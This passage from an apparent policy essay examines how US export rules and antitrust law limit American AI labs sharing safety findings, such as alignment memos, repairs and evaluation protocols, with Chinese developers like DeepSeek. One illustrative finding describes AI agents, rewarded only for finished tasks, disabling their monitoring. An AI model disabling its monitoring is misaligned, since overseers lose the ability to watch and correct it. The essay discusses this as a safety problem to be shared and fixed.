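The strongest legal argument against an exception is that it could leave companies less free than before. If BIS gives written permission to share some safety information, a cautious lawyer may infer that sharing anything else requires a license, since the permission would otherwise be unnecessary. For example, the lab can probably send DeepSeek its exact repair today without a license. If BIS then adopted a clause that permitted only an outline of a repair, the same transfer would look suspicious.

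The inference is legally wrong because an exception removes a license requirement that exists elsewhere in the EAR and can't create a new one. But companies made a similar inference after BIS listed Huawei. The temporary general license stated that exports to Huawei still required a license unless BIS had "explicitly authorized" them, and one of the listed permissions covered 5G standards work. ANSI had to argue that open standards meetings were not subject to the EAR "in the first place", so the permission had added no burden.

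Asking for clarification made some companies more cautious. BIS responded with the 2019 advisory opinion, which mostly listed prohibited activities, including non-public working groups, closed document sites and private presentations where participants released controlled technology. One corporate compliance officer told FreightWaves that BIS seemed to require the temporary license for any standards work that wasn't freely open to the public. That overstated the requirement, since a private meeting that releases no controlled technology needs no license.

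The later history is less clear. BIS acknowledged in 2024 that American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies where listed organizations other than Huawei took part. Some standards bodies had also begun to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet. But some of the companies' caution reflected a correct reading of the rules, since the 2020 permission covered only Huawei.

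Even a little extra caution could cancel an exception's benefit. In the earlier example of 20 findings, labs privately sent five to unlisted companies, and the exception led them to share two more. If lawyers reacted to the exception by blocking two of those five, the total number shared would not change.

Supporters can reply that BIS could expressly deny the implication. It already does something similar for classifications. Under BIS's rules on classification requests, nobody may cite a classification as evidence that the government has determined an item to be subject to the EAR. The specimen clause could have a ninth paragraph on the same model:

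> Nothing in this section makes any information subject to the EAR or creates a license requirement. Neither this section nor anyone's use of it is evidence that a transfer needed a license.

The second sentence matters because a lab might use the exception as a precaution when sending safety information to DeepSeek. Without that sentence, a lawyer would worry that officials could treat using the exception as an admission that the lab's earlier memos to DeepSeek had also needed licenses.

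This paragraph would give the lab a good defense in a penalty case, but it would only partly reassure a cautious company. Its lawyer would still not know whether a particular memo counts as technology, or whether BIS might send an "is informed" letter after an embarrassing leak. Published examples would help more, especially one stating that an alignment memo to an unlisted Chinese developer needed no license. With both, most companies would probably be at least as free as they are now, but with the paragraph alone, some would probably share less with DeepSeek, at least until they saw how BIS applied the exception.

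### What no export exception would cure

An export exception would not protect a lab from antitrust law. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The subscribers want an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports.

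The case began with an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for the industry to slow down and wrote that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the decision to go ahead without a waiver as evidence of intent. These are only allegations, but they could make a lawyer hesitate to ask BIS about an export. If the lab asked and then sent the memo before BIS replied, prosecutors might use its question to argue that any violation was willful.

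A warning about a fault is much easier to defend than an agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing its own progress for safety reasons. The lab could therefore tell DeepSeek about the monitoring fault and let DeepSeek decide what to do. The risk would rise if the two companies agreed to keep their agents off the market until both had a repair, because they would be coordinating what customers could buy. BIS's permission to share the repair would not be a defense for that agreement.

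Just Security reports that antitrust law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, even about security. So the engineers might not be able to check their finding with another American lab before calling anyone in Hangzhou.

Antitrust specialists have also debated whether to write an exception or issue guidance. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts consulted opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful, including letters in which the Justice Department reviews a company's plan in advance. One expert argued that agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can repair a bad law. That argument is weaker for an export exception, because BIS can amend one without Congress.

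Congressman Latta, who drafted the antitrust exemption described earlier, is also a sponsor of a similar July 2026 bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). It would require companies to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action. The risks it covers include adversaries' theft and distillation of American models, so its sponsors seem to have been more concerned with defending against Chinese developers than with cooperating with them.

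### Matching the material to a route

**Alignment findings** suit publication best. A general finding, such as the link between rewarding agents only for finished tasks and agents disabling monitoring, reveals little and helps every developer that trains agents similarly. Chinese co-authors can see the draft early if the lab wants their help. An exact repair is less suited to publication because its reward settings have commercial value. The lab can probably send it to DeepSeek now, but a listed developer should receive it only under an individual license.

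A multi-year license is the best fit for evaluation protocols when the recipient is listed. Labs usually write these tests well before sharing them, use them repeatedly and need to keep the questions private, so a slow initial review is tolerable. CAISI could examine the suite during that review. If BIS refused the license, an institute in Singapore could still write its own test. Labs can publish instructions for setting up and scoring a test, as long as the instructions don't reveal dangerous methods.

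After an incident, an American lab should warn the Chinese developer directly, and BIS guidance could confirm that a warning without technical details needs no license. If the incident could look like an attack, US officials should also contact Beijing. Sending technical details afterward is harder if the developer is on the Entity List. An engineer at Zhipu, for example, may need a log excerpt that same evening to check whether her agent has the fault, and the lab could send it in time only under an exception or a license it already had.
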